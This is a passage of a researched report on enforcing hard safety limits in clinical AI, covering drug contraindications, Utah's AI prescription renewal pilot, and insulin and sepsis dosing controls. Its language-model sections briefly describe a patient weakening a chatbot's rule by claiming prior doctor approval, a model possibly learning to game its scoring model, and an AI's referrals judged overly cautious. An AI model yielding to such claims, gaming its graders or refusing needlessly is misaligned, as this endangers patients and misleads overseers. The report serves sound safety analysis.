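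Two petitions, filed in 2012 and 2013, led the FDA to review the evidence. The agency concluded that metformin was safe for patients with mild kidney impairment and for some with moderate impairment. Studies also showed that doctors were already often prescribing it outside the label. Software that had enforced the original limit perfectly would have withheld a useful drug from many people who could safely take it. Huang and colleagues found that more patients with an eGFR between 30 and 44 used metformin after the limit changed.

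The new measure is looser for some patients and stricter for others. Under the 2021 equation, a 40-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5 has an eGFR of about 60. The old cut-off ruled out metformin for him, but the new limit permits it. A 75-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.3 has an eGFR of about 43. The old cut-off alone would have let her start metformin, but the FDA now advises against starting it at that eGFR.

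Stroke specialists revised some of their contraindications to thrombolysis in 2026. Thrombolysis uses a drug to dissolve a clot, which can limit the damage from a stroke but can also cause bleeding in the brain. The current American guideline, Prabhakaran's *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With AIS* (2026), replaced the 2018 edition and lists a modified approach to contraindications among its key updates. A pocket version, Guideline Central's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026), classes a previous brain haemorrhage, another stroke within three months and recent use of a direct oral anticoagulant (a type of blood thinner) as relative contraindications, which clinicians weigh for each patient. The neurology blog Neuronland's *AIS Guideline 2018-2026* (2026) lists all three as changes from 2018.

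Other conditions are still absolute contraindications, including infection of the heart's lining and severe clotting problems. The list also covers patients taking amyloid immunotherapy, an Alzheimer's treatment that reached the market after the 2018 edition. Revisions can therefore add absolute rules as well as remove them.

Classifying a contraindication as absolute or relative is partly a judgement based on thin evidence. The pocket version lists amyloid immunotherapy as an absolute contraindication to thrombolysis and recent use of a direct oral anticoagulant as a relative one, although the risk is unknown in both cases. The absolute list also includes recent spinal cord injury, for which thrombolysis is only "likely contraindicated". A developer who coded every item on the absolute list as a hard stop would make the software stricter than the list's wording.

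The clotting entry's default for missing data is the opposite of the one for new metformin patients. Clinicians should not give thrombolysis if the platelet count is below 100,000/mm³ or the INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, is above 1.7. But Guideline Central adds that if the patient has not recently taken warfarin or heparin, clinicians can start treatment before the clotting results arrive and stop if the results are abnormal. Waiting for a test does harm because faster treatment improves recovery from a stroke.

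Because contraindications change, a specification should record which edition of the label or guideline it came from and who must check for new editions.

### What regulators and legislators require

Most regulation covers how a manufacturer manages risk and leaves the individual rules to the manufacturer. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, ranks inherently safe design first among risk controls, protective measures second, and warnings and training last. For the insulin pump, these could be a reservoir too small to hold a fatal dose, an automatic cut-off at low blood sugar, and a warning in the manual. An enforcement layer that blocks metformin therefore ranks above an instruction for clinicians to check kidney function.

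Under the standard, each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and no outputs are listed as forbidden. If a risk exceeds those criteria and reducing it further is impractical, the manufacturer can still argue that the benefits outweigh it, so the criteria work as soft constraints.

FDA guidance is not legally binding, but it sets out what the agency expects of manufacturers. Its 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop devices covers machines, such as some insulin pumps, that measure something in the patient and adjust treatment automatically. It discusses fallback modes for when the device cannot control treatment safely, for example because a sensor has failed. Under separate guidance, finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing how it intends to change an AI model, how it will test the changes and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises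 the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes without a new application. A plan could require every retrained model to pass the same tests of its hard constraints before release. US law does not treat software as a device if it only advises clinicians who can review the basis for its advice, so this guidance does not cover such software.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. Its order of risk controls is similar to that of ISO 14971. These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, medical device developers must still follow the EU's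 existing device law.

Some US states have written their own rules. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited AI from making therapeutic decisions or communicating with clients as a therapist. The prohibition is absolute, so a company can't avoid it by showing that its system performs well.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which are built to meet people's social needs. It bars operators from letting these chatbots talk to users without a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referral to a crisis service. New York has had a similar law since November 2025. Companies still have to write most of the specification, including which messages count as a sign of self-harm. A chatbot that only answers questions about medicines may fall outside the definition of a companion chatbot.

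### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In Utah, a state office and Doctronic, a health technology company, set the rules in a contract. Doctronic's AI service has renewed prescriptions there since January 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, describes the programme as the first known US effort to rely solely on AI for renewals. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that state and federal law technically do not allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

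The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the AI renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has prescribed it before and it is on an attached list of about 190 drugs. The AI may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. Doctronic's clinical team drew up the drug list, which leaves out injectables and short-course antibiotics, according to the company's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*.

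Even when the drug is on the list, a case goes to a doctor if a national prescription database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if information conflicts, or if the patient may have complications from the medicine. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. If the AI can't match the patient to the prescription, it turns the request down and gives an email address for technical support.

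The drug list is a precise rule. Software can check a request against it, and any drug that nobody considered is forbidden by default. The rules for involving a doctor are much vaguer. Under one of them, a case goes to a doctor when its complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the contract does not specify them.

Public descriptions of the exclusions do not always match the list. Becker's reports that pain management drugs are excluded, but the list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib. According to the office's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI will not handle "controlled or addictive substances", yet the list includes a headache medicine with butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. Accounts of the safeguards differ too. Under the contract, doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy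 and review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Becker's and *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) both report that the first 250 are counted separately for each group of medicines, which would mean far more checking.

Metformin is on the list, and the contract's workflow has the AI ask whether the patient has had the appropriate monitoring tests, but it sets no kidney-function limit and no maximum age for a result. Doctronic screens for contraindications with a commercial drug database. Such a check can apply the limit of 30 only if it has the patient's eGFR, which many patients would not know. In May 2026, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and compared this with the information clinicians elsewhere usually have when they renew a prescription.

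Early results suggest that missing tests matter in practice. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the pilot's first five months, when the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 percent. They judged 31 percent of the AI's referrals overly cautious. By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites.

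Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot agreement only after it was signed. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter about the pilot (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The board wanted the pilot suspended and said the state should have consulted it first, but the department declined to end the pilot (KSL, *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*).

*Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes three more pilots that Utah announced on 5 October 2026. August AI will also renew prescriptions, but only for stable adults, whom it will screen for suicidality. Nolla Health's system will prescribe for mild to moderate acne. The ban on new prescriptions is therefore absolute for Doctronic but not a general rule for AI in Utah.

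### Who answers for a missing rule?

Each group that writes rules knows some things the others do not.

| Who writes the rule | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Doctronic's triggers for involving a doctor | They know what the software can check | They have a commercial interest in the result |
| Clinicians | Pausing insulin when feeding stops | They know how care works on the ward | They may miss failures they have never seen |
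| Guideline bodies | Contraindications to thrombolysis | They review the evidence and vote on recommendations | They write for readers who can use judgement |
| Drug regulators | The eGFR limit for metformin | They can require changes to every label | Revision can take many years |
| Legislators | Illinois's ban on AI therapy | Their rules bind every company in the state | Broad wording is hard to correct |

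Clinicians have also written rules for chatbots. Whoever writes a rule, it can still fail on data from another hospital.

If a system breaks a written rule, investigators can compare what it did with the text, but if nobody wrote the rule, they first have to establish that someone should have. A doctor who signs a prescription is an obvious person to hold responsible. For example, a doctor who prescribes metformin to a patient with an eGFR of 20 can face a licensing board or a lawsuit even if the software gave no warning.

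The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defect without the patient having to prove negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

Utah's contract removes some of the usual professional accountability. As long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, the state licensing division will not take enforcement action over the AI's renewals. It also will not discipline a clinician who was only the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue Doctronic, and the company has agreed to cover claims against the office and the division. According to Becker's, Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. But Michelle Mello of Stanford, in a commentary that TechTarget describes, finds the contract unclear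 about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients.

Suppose the AI renewed metformin for someone whose kidneys had failed since their last blood test. Doctronic could say it had followed every step in the contract, which contains no rule about how recent an eGFR must be. The patient could reply that the company had also promised to have an effective plan to minimise "both identified and unknown risks". A court would have to decide whether that general promise required the company to check the patient's kidney function.

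## How are hard limits enforced on systems that choose doses and treatments?

Developers can apply a limit at three points. During training, they can change the reward so that the system learns to avoid forbidden doses. Before each decision, they can remove the forbidden doses from its options. After the decision, an enforcement layer can check the chosen dose and either block it or clamp it to the nearest permitted value.

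Suppose a system recommends a fluid rate of 0, 50, 100 or 200 mL an hour, and a rule forbids more than 100 for patients with heart failure. Changing the reward makes the system less likely to choose 200 for these patients. Removing the forbidden option means it can choose only 0, 50 or 100. With a clamp, the system can still choose 200, but the patient receives 100.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it depends on |
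|---|---|---|
| Changing the reward | Nothing for an individual patient, though breaches usually become rarer | Training examples in which breaches occur |
| Removing forbidden actions | The system never chooses a forbidden action, judged by the recorded facts | At least one permitted action in every situation |
| Checking or clamping afterwards | No forbidden dose gets past the check, judged by the recorded facts | Every dose passing through the check, and a safe fallback |

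Removal and clamping can lead to different treatments. If a system chooses an antibiotic dose above the limit, clamping reduces it to the highest permitted dose, which may be too weak to cure the infection. Removing the forbidden doses before the system chooses lets it compare the permitted doses with other antibiotics. But clamping needs no access to the learned model, so developers can replace the model without rebuilding the check.

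### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It learned from hospital records, with a positive reward for each patient who was alive 90 days after admission and a negative one for each who died. The first version, from 2018, was a proof of concept that its developers did not intend for real use.

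Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, checked it against four hazards they defined from expert opinion and earlier research. In the table, blood pressure is the average over a heartbeat, in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

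| Unsafe decision | When it counts as unsafe | How often clinicians made it in that situation |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Blood pressure below 55 | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose | Blood pressure above 95 | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Blood pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | 356 of 661 (54%) |
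| Highest fluid dose, over 240 mL an hour | Blood pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

Clinicians made an unsafe decision at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points in the records, or about 2.2 percent. (The table's counts add up to more because the definitions overlap.) The AI Clinician would have made an unsafe decision at 20,079. It did better than clinicians on three of the hazards, but for withholding fluid when both pressures were low, the difference was not statistically significant.

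The comparison is hard to interpret because clinicians may have had good reasons for their decisions that nobody recorded. Patients whose very low blood pressure went untreated tended to be less ill otherwise. Some patients were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment, although the researchers had tried to exclude them. Doctors also deliberately raise blood pressure in some patients with brain injuries or bleeding around the brain.

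Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a value chosen by trial and error. The retrained version still recommended an unsafe decision 18,929 times, or in 1.9 percent of all decisions. That was 12 percent fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians made and about 6 percent fewer than the original system recommended.

The researchers concluded that the extra safety had reduced performance only slightly. On their scale, the estimated value of the system's decisions fell from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians scored 0. But the scale is based on the reward, which now included the penalties, and the estimate is for advice that nobody followed, so it is weak evidence about how patients would have fared.

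### Why a penalty leaves some violations

The penalty is a soft constraint, like the one in the gentamicin example, so the system still recommends an unsafe action if the action's score before the penalty is more than 30 points above that of the best safe one.

Grouping patients can also dilute the penalty. Suppose a system makes the same recommendation for a group of 100 similar patients, and only 10 of them have a blood pressure below 55. Withholding treatment incurs the 30-point penalty for those 10 alone, so the average penalty across the group is 3 points.

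The training data also matter, because Festor and colleagues penalised unsafe decisions that clinicians had made. If no clinician in the records gave the highest vasopressor dose to a certain kind of patient, the system had no penalised example to learn from for such patients.

Developers can raise the penalty for harm, but even a large penalty did not eliminate harm in a simulated insulin system. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, describes a reinforcement-learning controller that lost 15,000 points whenever blood glucose fell to 39 mg/dL or below, a life-threatening level, and could earn at most 1,000 points in a single step. It still had a catastrophic failure rate, defined as glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL, of 2.79 percent in simulated adults and 4.93 percent in simulated adolescents. Insulin acts over several hours, so a controller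 has to learn which of many earlier doses caused a dangerous low.

### Removing forbidden actions

The AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, so developers could remove the unsafe ones before each decision. For a patient with a blood pressure below 55, for example, they would remove every combination with no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour. The system would then choose the best remaining combination. On the same records, this would have reduced the number of unsafe decisions from 18,929 to zero, because the rules used to count unsafe decisions would also remove them from the options.

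The system would always have a permitted option, since none of the four rules forbids a moderate dose of both treatments. Developers have reason to check this whenever they use this method, because with enough rules about heart failure, kidney disease and bleeding, some patients might have no permitted combination left.

Festor and colleagues describe their hazards as limits on the system's possible actions, but they enforced them through the reward. That may have been the better choice for these hazards, because clinicians can name patients who need an unusually high blood pressure, and there is no agreed cut-off for high or low pressure. Removing the hazardous actions would have withheld the highest vasopressor dose from every patient with a blood pressure above 95 mmHg, including those whose doctors wanted it high.

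If developers remove actions only after training, the system may plan badly. It might withhold fluid now because it learned to give the highest dose at the next decision, but that dose will be forbidden. Training it with the same actions removed lets it learn to start treatment earlier.

### How GlucOS clamps an insulin dose

GlucOS is an experimental system from the University of California, Davis, for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, and a phone app controls an insulin pump. In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues aimed to let people choose any learned model for their dosing and stay safe even if the model was faulty or malicious.

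Too much insulin can kill within hours, and nobody can remove it once the pump has delivered it. The simplest way to avoid an overdose is to respond only to glucose that the sensor has already measured. But injected insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully, so a system that waits for glucose to rise after a meal is always late. A learned model can predict the rise and give insulin sooner, but its prediction may be wrong.

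GlucOS runs a safe model and a learned model side by side. The safe model uses a standard calculation based on measured glucose and the insulin still active in the body. The learned model can be of any type, including a neural network. After each sensor reading, both models propose a pump rate for the next 30 minutes. GlucOS uses the learned model's rate unless, over the past three hours, that model has given more insulin than the safe model would have by more than an allowed amount.

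The allowance is three hours' worth of background insulin, the steady supply that a person needs even without eating. For someone who needs 1 unit an hour, the allowance is 3 units. Suppose the learned model has already used 2.4 units of it and now predicts a large meal:

```
Remaining allowance:  3.0 − 2.4                        = 0.6 units
Safe model proposes   1 unit/hour for 30 minutes       = 0.5 units
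Learned model proposes 4 units/hour for 30 minutes     = 2.0 units
Extra requested:      2.0 − 0.5                        = 1.5 units
Extra permitted                                        = 0.6 units
Clamped dose:         0.5 + 0.6                        = 1.1 units
```

The pump therefore runs at 2.2 units an hour instead of 4. If the meal arrives, the extra insulin offsets the glucose from it. If the meal doesn't arrive, the body's background glucose production should offset the extra insulin over the next three hours. A similar limit stops the learned model from giving too little insulin.

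This approach assumes that all correct dosing methods deliver about the same total over a long enough period and differ mainly in timing. The learned model can therefore give insulin earlier without changing the total. As the three-hour window moves forward, old doses drop out of it and the learned model can use that part of the allowance again. If the learned model is persistently faulty, protection depends on the safe model reducing its own proposals in response to the extra insulin. A separate check stops all insulin if measured or predicted glucose reaches a shut-off level.

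The guarantee limits the dose but not how far the patient's glucose can fall. If 1 unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, 3 extra units could lower it by 150, and the body may not release glucose quickly enough to compensate. The 2024 version of *GlucOS* acknowledges that a wrong prediction could cause low glucose in the worst case.

### When the body changes

The safe model needs an accurate estimate of how strongly a person responds to insulin, but that response can change suddenly. During exercise, the body absorbs glucose without insulin. If a jogger becomes twice as sensitive to insulin, a normal dose lowers their glucose by twice the expected amount. The same problem can arise if the pump's tube enters a vein. In both cases, the safe model's proposed doses are too high, so staying close to them no longer protects the person.

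GlucOS deals with this through a "biological invariant", a check of the model's predictions against the person's body. Every five minutes it compares the change in glucose that the software calculated for the past 30 minutes with the change that occurred:

```
calculated change − actual change ≤ 30 mg/dL
```

Falls count as negative changes. If the software calculated a fall of 20 and glucose fell by 40, the difference is 20 and insulin delivery continues. If glucose fell by 55, the difference is 35 and GlucOS stops delivering insulin.

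Delivery resumes if the difference returns to the permitted range within two hours. Otherwise, GlucOS alerts the person and switches to manual dosing. The pump then supplies only background insulin, and the person decides on any further doses. The background supply matters because a complete lack of insulin can also kill, though it usually takes days. Only the person can switch automated dosing back on.

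If glucose is higher than calculated, GlucOS does nothing, because the person may have eaten. This reflects the greater immediate danger of low glucose, but the 2024 version warns that stopping insulin could also be dangerous for someone with high glucose and little active insulin left.

When sensor readings are missing, GlucOS falls back more gradually. It first switches from the learned model to the safe model, which can estimate a few missing values. After a gap of around 30 minutes, it switches to manual dosing.

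The threshold shows how much a time limit matters in a specification. The current version allows a difference of 30 mg/dL in 30 minutes, while the 2024 version describes a stricter threshold of 30 mg/dL per hour. Both report the same results for one user over 90 days, so it is unclear which threshold produced them. His readings broke the rule 9 percent of the time, but the longest breach lasted 65 minutes, under the two-hour limit. In the one week the researchers reviewed by hand, exercise caused all five breaches.

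### Pump checks and proofs

Even if the system chooses the correct dose, an error in sending it to the pump can give the person the wrong amount. The pump driver, the software that turns commands into messages for the pump, has about 14,500 lines of code. If it sent a command for 3 units twice, the person would receive 6 units.

GlucOS therefore places another check between the driver and the pump. It compares each insulin message with the command GlucOS issued. If the driver adds, changes or drops a command, the check rejects further commands and starts manual dosing. If the dropped command was meant to cancel a dose, insulin would keep flowing, so the check sends its own cancellation directly to the pump.

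Venugopalan and colleagues tested this by attaching a pump to a stuffed animal and altering the driver to interfere with its commands. The check caught every altered command. It also raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by one person.

They used formal methods, which apply mathematical proof to software, on the most critical code. They stated 31 properties that eight functions had to satisfy, such as a minimum gap of 4.2 minutes between certain doses and a ban on negative insulin rates. While trying to prove these properties, they found nine bugs. Seven allowed invalid delivery commands, including negative doses, doses lasting zero seconds and doses that ended before they started. The bugs were all outside the core dosing calculations, in less prominent code such as the handling of user settings, which testers might not have examined as closely.

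The proofs have two important limits. First, the proof tool could not read Swift, the programming language used for the app, so the team translated the critical functions by hand, line by line. They tested both versions, but a translation error could still mean that the proofs cover slightly different code from the app. Second, the proof about the biological invariant applies only when glucose readings are within 10 percent of the true value and pump records are within 1 percent.

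### What the GlucOS tests found

The researchers tested the clamp on 21 simulated patients. Their main measure was time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The American Diabetes Association recommends at least 70 percent.

With a learned model working correctly and no clamp, average time in range was 88.44 percent. When the model was made to give ten times its normal doses without the clamp, time in range fell to 0 percent and every simulated patient had low glucose all the time. With the clamp, average time in range was 78.22 percent. The clamp also kept average time in range above 70 percent when the model gave only a tenth of its normal doses.

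This is strong evidence that the clamp can prevent a catastrophic overdose, at least in simulation, but it does not show that patients avoided dangerously low glucose. On average, they spent 21.78 percent of the time out of range, more than five hours a day. Venugopalan and colleagues do not report how much of that time was below 70 mg/dL, and a patient could be in range 78 percent of the time and still spend half an hour a day at 40 mg/dL.

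The average could also hide one patient who did badly. If 20 patients were in range 80 percent of the time and a 21st only 42 percent, the average would still be about 78 percent. A test of a hard constraint should therefore report the lowest glucose and the time below range for each patient, as well as the average.

The results by age group are for the correctly working model, so they show what the clamp costs when nothing is wrong.

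| Time in range with | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 88.25% | 81.98% | 77.31% |
| Learned model without clamp | 93.49% | 85.23% | 86.60% |
| Learned model with clamp | 92.88% | 82.38% | 85.42% |

With the clamp, adults and children kept nearly all the benefit of the learned model. Among adolescents, the model improved time in range by 3.25 percentage points without the clamp but by only 0.40 with it. The clamp's allowance was apparently too small to permit much of the extra insulin that helped them. Raising it would recover some of the benefit but would also let a faulty model give a larger overdose.

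The simulations could not test the biological invariant, because existing simulators do not include changes in how the body responds to insulin. The evidence for it comes from a single person, called Bob in the paper, who began using the full system in November 2023. During a reported week with the learned model, he spent 97.2 percent of the time in range, up from 96.3 percent with the safe model, and had no low glucose. The learned model's commands controlled the pump 39.9 percent of the time and the safe model's 27.1 percent, and the two models gave the same command the rest of the time. By July 2025 he had replaced the learned model with a set of dosing rules, which was possible because the clamp does not depend on how the other model works.

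Six students used GlucOS only for alerts, so it never controlled their insulin. The app projected the last 20 minutes of readings forward by 15 minutes and warned them of a likely low, giving them time to eat sugar. Over two months, their average time with low glucose fell from 2.7 to 1.6 percent. The study had no comparison group, and it provides no evidence about the safety of automated dosing.

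### A language model that controls insulin

Sarkar used the heavily penalised controller described above to train two language models, including an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1. Each learned to match the controller's doses when given a written summary of the patient's glucose, its recent trend and active insulin. The language model also explains each dose in plain language, but the software does not accept a dose as safe because the explanation is convincing.

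A fixed override layer checks each dose before it reaches the pump. One rule caps the insulin active in the patient's body and reduces any dose that would exceed the cap. Another blocks everything except background insulin when glucose is fairly low and falling fast, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL a minute. If the dose contradicts the model's explanation, such as a large dose alongside a statement that glucose is falling rapidly, the system returns to a preset background rate and alerts a human.

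Like GlucOS, Sarkar's design keeps the learned model from controlling the pump directly. It applies fixed limits to active insulin and falling glucose, whereas GlucOS compares the learned model's doses with those of a second dosing method. Fixed limits are easier to explain, but they allow any dose below the cap, even if a safe controller would give none. The paper calls its approach formal safety verification, but it describes checks on each dose as the system runs, not a proof like those for GlucOS.

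The controller has been through simulation only, with ten adults and ten adolescents. The simulated patients ate meals without telling the system.

| Group | Treatment | Time in range | Catastrophic failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Manual dosing with realistic errors | 69.78% | 0.35% |
| Adults | Reinforcement-learning controller | 69.12% | 2.79% |
| Adults | LLaMA with override layer | 73.50% | 1.60% |
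| Adolescents | Manual dosing with realistic errors | 70.23% | 0.00% |
| Adolescents | Reinforcement-learning controller | 63.72% | 4.93% |
| Adolescents | LLaMA with override layer | 64.33% | 1.48% |

In adults, the language model achieved the best average time in range, but its rate of catastrophic failure was more than four times that of manual dosing. Comparing only the averages would have favored the language model. Manual dosing had an advantage, however, because it received meal information in advance.

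The override layer could have worked perfectly in every one of those failures. If glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 3 mg/dL a minute, it will reach 70 in ten minutes, and blocking new doses doesn't counteract the insulin the patient received an hour earlier. The rules restrict only what the pump delivers from then on, so they can't control everything that has already affected the patient's glucose and contributed to the failure.

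Sarkar reports no results with the layer switched off, so the layer's contribution is unknown. Sarkar suggests that converting the controller's decisions into text smoothed some of its extreme doses, which might explain the lower failure rate even if the layer had no effect. The results also need independent confirmation, since a note describes them as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites an earlier paper.

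### Systems without mealtime doses

Many automated insulin systems still rely on the user to announce meals. Fully closed-loop systems aim to remove that task, so their software must detect or predict every meal. Limits on early doses then matter more, because a false prediction can cause the system to give insulin for a meal the user never eats.

Human trials of such systems are under way or complete, though the early ones are small. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults with type 1 diabetes spent seven days using a compact neural-network controller and seven days on their usual care. *Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues, 2026) reports a multicentre randomised trial. These trials can measure how well a controller works in daily life, but testing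 whether its limits stop a tenfold overdose would require deliberately causing a fault, which researchers cannot ethically do in people.

Insulet, which makes the pump used with GlucOS, is developing a fully closed-loop system for type 2 diabetes. Its chief medical officer, Trang Ly, told MedTech Dive that the system has no settings for anyone to enter and no button for a mealtime dose. This design prevents some human errors, including the invalid settings behind several of the GlucOS bugs. But it also makes manual dosing a harder fallback, because a person who needed mealtime insulin when the automation stopped would have to take it another way, such as with an injection pen.

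## How are absolute rules enforced on systems that work in language?

Software can enforce a maximum insulin dose by reducing any larger dose to the limit. A chatbot's reply has no single number to limit, so software must work out what the patient meant and what they are being told to do before it can apply a rule.

Suppose a patient writes to a clinic's chatbot, "I'm worn out and the pain is worse. How many of my painkillers can I take tonight, and can you order me some more?" The clinic has three absolute rules. The chatbot must give a crisis number when a message shows a risk of suicide, never give a dose, and never order a controlled drug. The patient could be asking an ordinary question about pain relief or thinking about an overdose.

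Developers can enforce the rules by writing them into the chatbot's instructions, training the model to follow them, adding a second model that filters replies, applying fixed rules to facts about the conversation, or limiting what the chatbot can do in other software. Many systems combine several of these methods.

### Instructions in the prompt

Developers usually start by putting the rule in the system prompt, text that the model receives before the patient's message. The model generates its reply from both. An instruction such as "never give a dose" makes a forbidden reply less likely, but no separate mechanism stops the model from writing one. The patient can also weaken the instruction's effect, for instance by writing that a doctor has already approved extra tablets.

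*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions that change with the question. A small language model first sorts each question into one of six risk categories and looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy. It can also ask the patient multiple-choice questions to get missing information. Software then adds matching instructions, such as "do not prescribe", to the prompt of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On 466 adversarial patient questions from the PatientSafeBench benchmark, the violation rate fell from 19.7 percent with a generic prompt to 2.8 percent with the added instructions.

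The improvement varied by category. Overconfident diagnoses fell from 30.3 percent of answers in their category to none. When people asked for a prescription or a dose, as the patient in the example does, violations fell from 57.7 to 11.3 percent. Judging by the category rates, these requests produced about 11 of the 13 remaining violations.

The scoring was strict, which may have inflated the baseline. In its opening example, the paper classes GPT-4o-mini's answer to a woman who is six months pregnant and asks about aspirin as prescribing. The model tells her to consult her healthcare provider before taking any medicine, and adds that doctors sometimes recommend low doses for women at risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

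### Safety training

Training changes the model itself, so that it tends to follow a rule even without an instruction. One common method uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one and less likely to give answers like the rejected one. Like the penalties used to train dosing systems, this makes breaches rarer but not impossible, and an ambiguous message may resemble nothing in the training data.

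Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, automated the choice of pairs. For each medical question, a model with 7 billion parameters generated eight answers. A scoring model then used a graph of about 847,000 linked drugs, diseases and clinical findings to rate how safe each answer would be for the patient's body. The ratings determined the pairs, and the team repeated the process for five rounds with new answers each time.

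They tested the result on 500 synthetic scenarios that experts wrote to provoke unsafe advice. The table gives the share of answers that failed, first according to the scoring model used in training, then according to a separate program with fixed rules about drugs and body chemistry.

| Version of the model | Failed by the scoring model | Failed by the separate rule checker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | 30.5% | 34.8% |
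| Medical training, plus a rule check and up to three corrections | 20.6% | 16.3% |
| New training method, no check on answers | 9.2% | 13.6% |

The 9.2 percent comes from the same scoring model that chose the training pairs, so the trained model may partly have learned whatever raises that score. The rule checker, which was not used in training, failed more of the answers but showed a similar improvement over ordinary training, which suggests that the gain is real. Blinded physicians reviewed 100 answers per method and also found fewer physiologically impossible statements, 5.1 percent against 14.1. Even so, about 20 of the 500 answers were moderate or severe violations by the paper's count, and nothing in the finished system would stop such answers from reaching a patient.

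The middle row shows how a check can fail to enforce a rule. That version ran the rule checker on its own answers and rewrote any that failed, but 16.3 percent of its final answers still failed the same check. Apparently the software released the last attempt whether or not it passed. To make the rule a hard constraint, it would have had to withhold any answer that still failed.

### Learned filters

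A learned filter is a second model that reads the patient's message or the draft reply and decides whether it breaks a rule. Because this enforcement layer learned its behaviour from data, it might classify the painkiller message as an ordinary question and let a dose through, or it might treat every tired patient as suicidal.

CareGuardAI adds two such filters after its instructions. Each uses an 8-billion-parameter language model to score the draft from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and the other for false or illogical claims. The software releases the reply if both scores are 2 or lower, and otherwise has GPT-4o-mini rewrite it, up to three times. By this standard, the full system answered 98.7 percent of the PatientSafeBench questions acceptably, compared with 84.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini alone. On two other benchmarks, the system reached 99.8 and 99.5 percent.

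These figures measure how often the filters approved a reply, because the same filters controlled release and supplied the scores. A separate test on 200 medical questions, each with one true and one invented answer, gives some idea of their accuracy. Given a random true answer and a random invented one from this test, the false-claims filter would rate the invented one as riskier about 77 percent of the time. A filter that makes this many mistakes cannot establish that 99.5 percent of replies are reliable.

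The paper also gives two accounts of what happens after three failed rewrites. In the text, the system blocks the reply and advises the patient to see a professional. In the step-by-step algorithm, it returns the final rewrite and sends the case to a "fallback or escalation protocol". If a developer followed the algorithm literally, a patient could receive a reply that the filters had rejected three times.

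### Fixed rules on extracted facts

A fact extractor turns the message and the draft reply into a list of named facts, and ordinary code applies the rules to that list. The same facts always give the same outcome. When the code blocks a reply, staff can see which fact and which rule caused it.

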